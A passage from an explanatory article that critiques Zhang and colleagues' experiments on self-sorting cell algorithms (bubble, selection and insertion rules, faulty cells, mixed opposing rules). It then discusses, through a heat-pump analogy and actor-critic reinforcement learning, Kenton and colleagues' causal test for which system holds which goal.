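The rules explain both columns. Bubble cells can't pass an immovable cell, just as James's iron filings never get round the card, so they sort themselves separately on each side of it. This usually leaves one error on its left and another on its right. Selection cells can swap places with distant cells, so they sort the rest of the row and leave only the immovable cell out of place.

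A milder fault left a cell unable to start a swap, though others could still move it. Rows of bubble cells then averaged 0, 0.8 and 2.64 errors with one, two and three faulty cells. The last figure is higher than the published rule allows. Under that rule, bubble cells keep swapping until every adjacent pair that includes a working cell is in order, so errors can remain only between adjacent faulty cells, and three faulty cells can leave at most two. Either some runs stopped too soon or the program differs from its description.

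Zhang and colleagues also report that the rows show "delayed gratification", meaning that sortedness sometimes falls before it rises further. As the number of faulty cells went from none to three, their index of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 to 0.37 in rows of bubble cells and from 1.1 to 1.19 in rows of insertion cells. They compare this behaviour to Romeo's ability to move away from Juliet to get round a wall.

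The comparison doesn't hold for the bubble and insertion rules, because their backward steps come from the way the researchers measured progress. They counted how many cells are out of order relative to their left neighbour. The row 2, 4, 1, 3 has one such cell. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which has two, so sortedness falls. But the same swap reduces the total number of out-of-order pairs, neighbours or not, from three to two. Every swap by a bubble or insertion cell reduces this total by exactly one, so by this measure the row never moves away from its goal.

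A random row of 100 different numbers has 2,475 pairs in the wrong order on average. The researchers reported close to that many swaps, about 2,449 with bubble cells and 2,483 with insertion cells.

Zhang and colleagues then mixed cells that followed different rules. When all the cells sorted in the same direction, every mixture ended up fully sorted. When the two kinds of cell sorted in opposite directions, none did. All three of these rows started with a sortedness of about 50:

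| Cells sorting into increasing order | Cells sorting into decreasing order | Final sortedness |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Bubble | 42.5 |
| Bubble | Insertion | 73.7 |
| Insertion | Selection | 38.3 |

Since a high score means increasing order, the researchers rank bubble cells as the most effective, then selection cells, then insertion cells. But they tried each pair in only one arrangement. Insertion cells look only to their left and selection cells start from the left, so the ranking might change if the two kinds of cell in a pair swapped directions.

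Opposed rules don't guarantee that both sides are acting. If the insertion cells in the second row never started a swap, the bubble cells would still put every pair that included a bubble cell in increasing order, but they would never change the order of the insertion cells relative to one another. Wherever an insertion cell was larger than the next insertion cell, any bubble cells between the two would move away, leaving one error. With 50 insertion cells in random order, this would happen about 24 or 25 times, giving a final sortedness of about 75.

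The measured value was 73.7, so the insertion cells probably did very little. Their rule lets them act only when all the cells to their left are in order, and the bubble cells keep disrupting that order. The row looks more like one kind of cell working among passive obstacles than two kinds in conflict. Running it again with the insertion cells switched off would show which description is correct.

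Counting swaps would also help detect conflict, because sortedness can hold steady whether the cells have stopped moving or keep swapping indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues ended a run when its sortedness stopped changing, though they note that individual cells can still move after the row reaches equilibrium. Two neighbouring bubble cells sorting in opposite directions would swap places forever, a clear case of conflict, but none of the three mixtures combined cells of the same kind.

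### Whether the cells have goals

Zhang and colleagues count an end state as a goal if the system can, to some extent, reach it despite various obstacles. By that standard, the ball in the bowl has a goal too. Bubble cells meet the stricter standard for seeking, at least in the limited sense that a thermostat does. If someone reverses a swap, the cells swap back. A false reading of a neighbour's number would also make a cell swap when it shouldn't.

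The cells' rules seem to use feedback, although the researchers call them "purely open-loop with no feedback" because no step checks whether an action worked. A bubble cell compares itself with its neighbours again before every swap, so the result of one swap affects what it does next. This local feedback is enough to sort the row, even though nothing monitors the row's overall order.

Cells following the same rule also tended to gather during sorting, although this is not part of any rule. In a mixture of bubble and selection cells, the share of neighbours of the same kind peaked at 72 per cent, compared with 65 per cent when both groups followed the same rule. The researchers suggest that such behaviour can be directed towards a particular value. But cells that move at different speeds would also separate for a time. To show that clustering is a goal, an experimenter would have to scatter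 a cluster halfway through sorting and see whether the cells change what they do to re-form it.

### Which goal each side follows

When the opposing systems can adapt to changes in the consequences of their actions, the causal test can show which system has which goal. Suppose two growers share the room with the two heat pumps, and each controls one pump. One grows orchids that do best at 24 °C, and the other grows lettuces that do best at 20 °C.

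The growers' settings may not match the temperatures they want, so an observer who inferred their goals from the settings could get both wrong. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the orchid grower's pump is set to 24 °C. The lettuce grower must choose a setting of 16.4 °C to bring the room to 20 °C. The orchid grower would then need a setting of about 32 °C to bring it back to 24 °C.

The experimenter can instead change what each grower has to gain, for example by replacing the orchids with a variety that does best at 26 °C. The orchid grower turns the pump up, and the lettuce grower turns the other one down in response to that new setting, not out of any concern for the orchids. Kenton and colleagues' procedure rules out such indirect responses by holding everything else fixed, including the other grower's rule for choosing a setting. If the orchid grower's setting can't change, the lettuce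 grower has no reason to respond to the new orchids. The experimenter also changes the lettuces while holding the lettuce grower's setting fixed, to test whether the orchid grower responds to them.

Kenton and colleagues use the same reasoning to separate the actor from the critic in reinforcement learning. If actions start to have different effects, the actor's choices change only because the critic's estimates have changed. The actor doesn't respond if the critic's rule is held fixed, because its goal is just to choose the action that the critic rates highest. The critic responds directly, because its goal is to predict the reward correctly.

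If the growers shared all their profits, each would respond to both crops, and the procedure would treat them as one agent. One could still heat the same air that the other was cooling if their thermometers gave different readings. An observer could detect this conflict from the pumps' electricity meters but not from the growers' goals.
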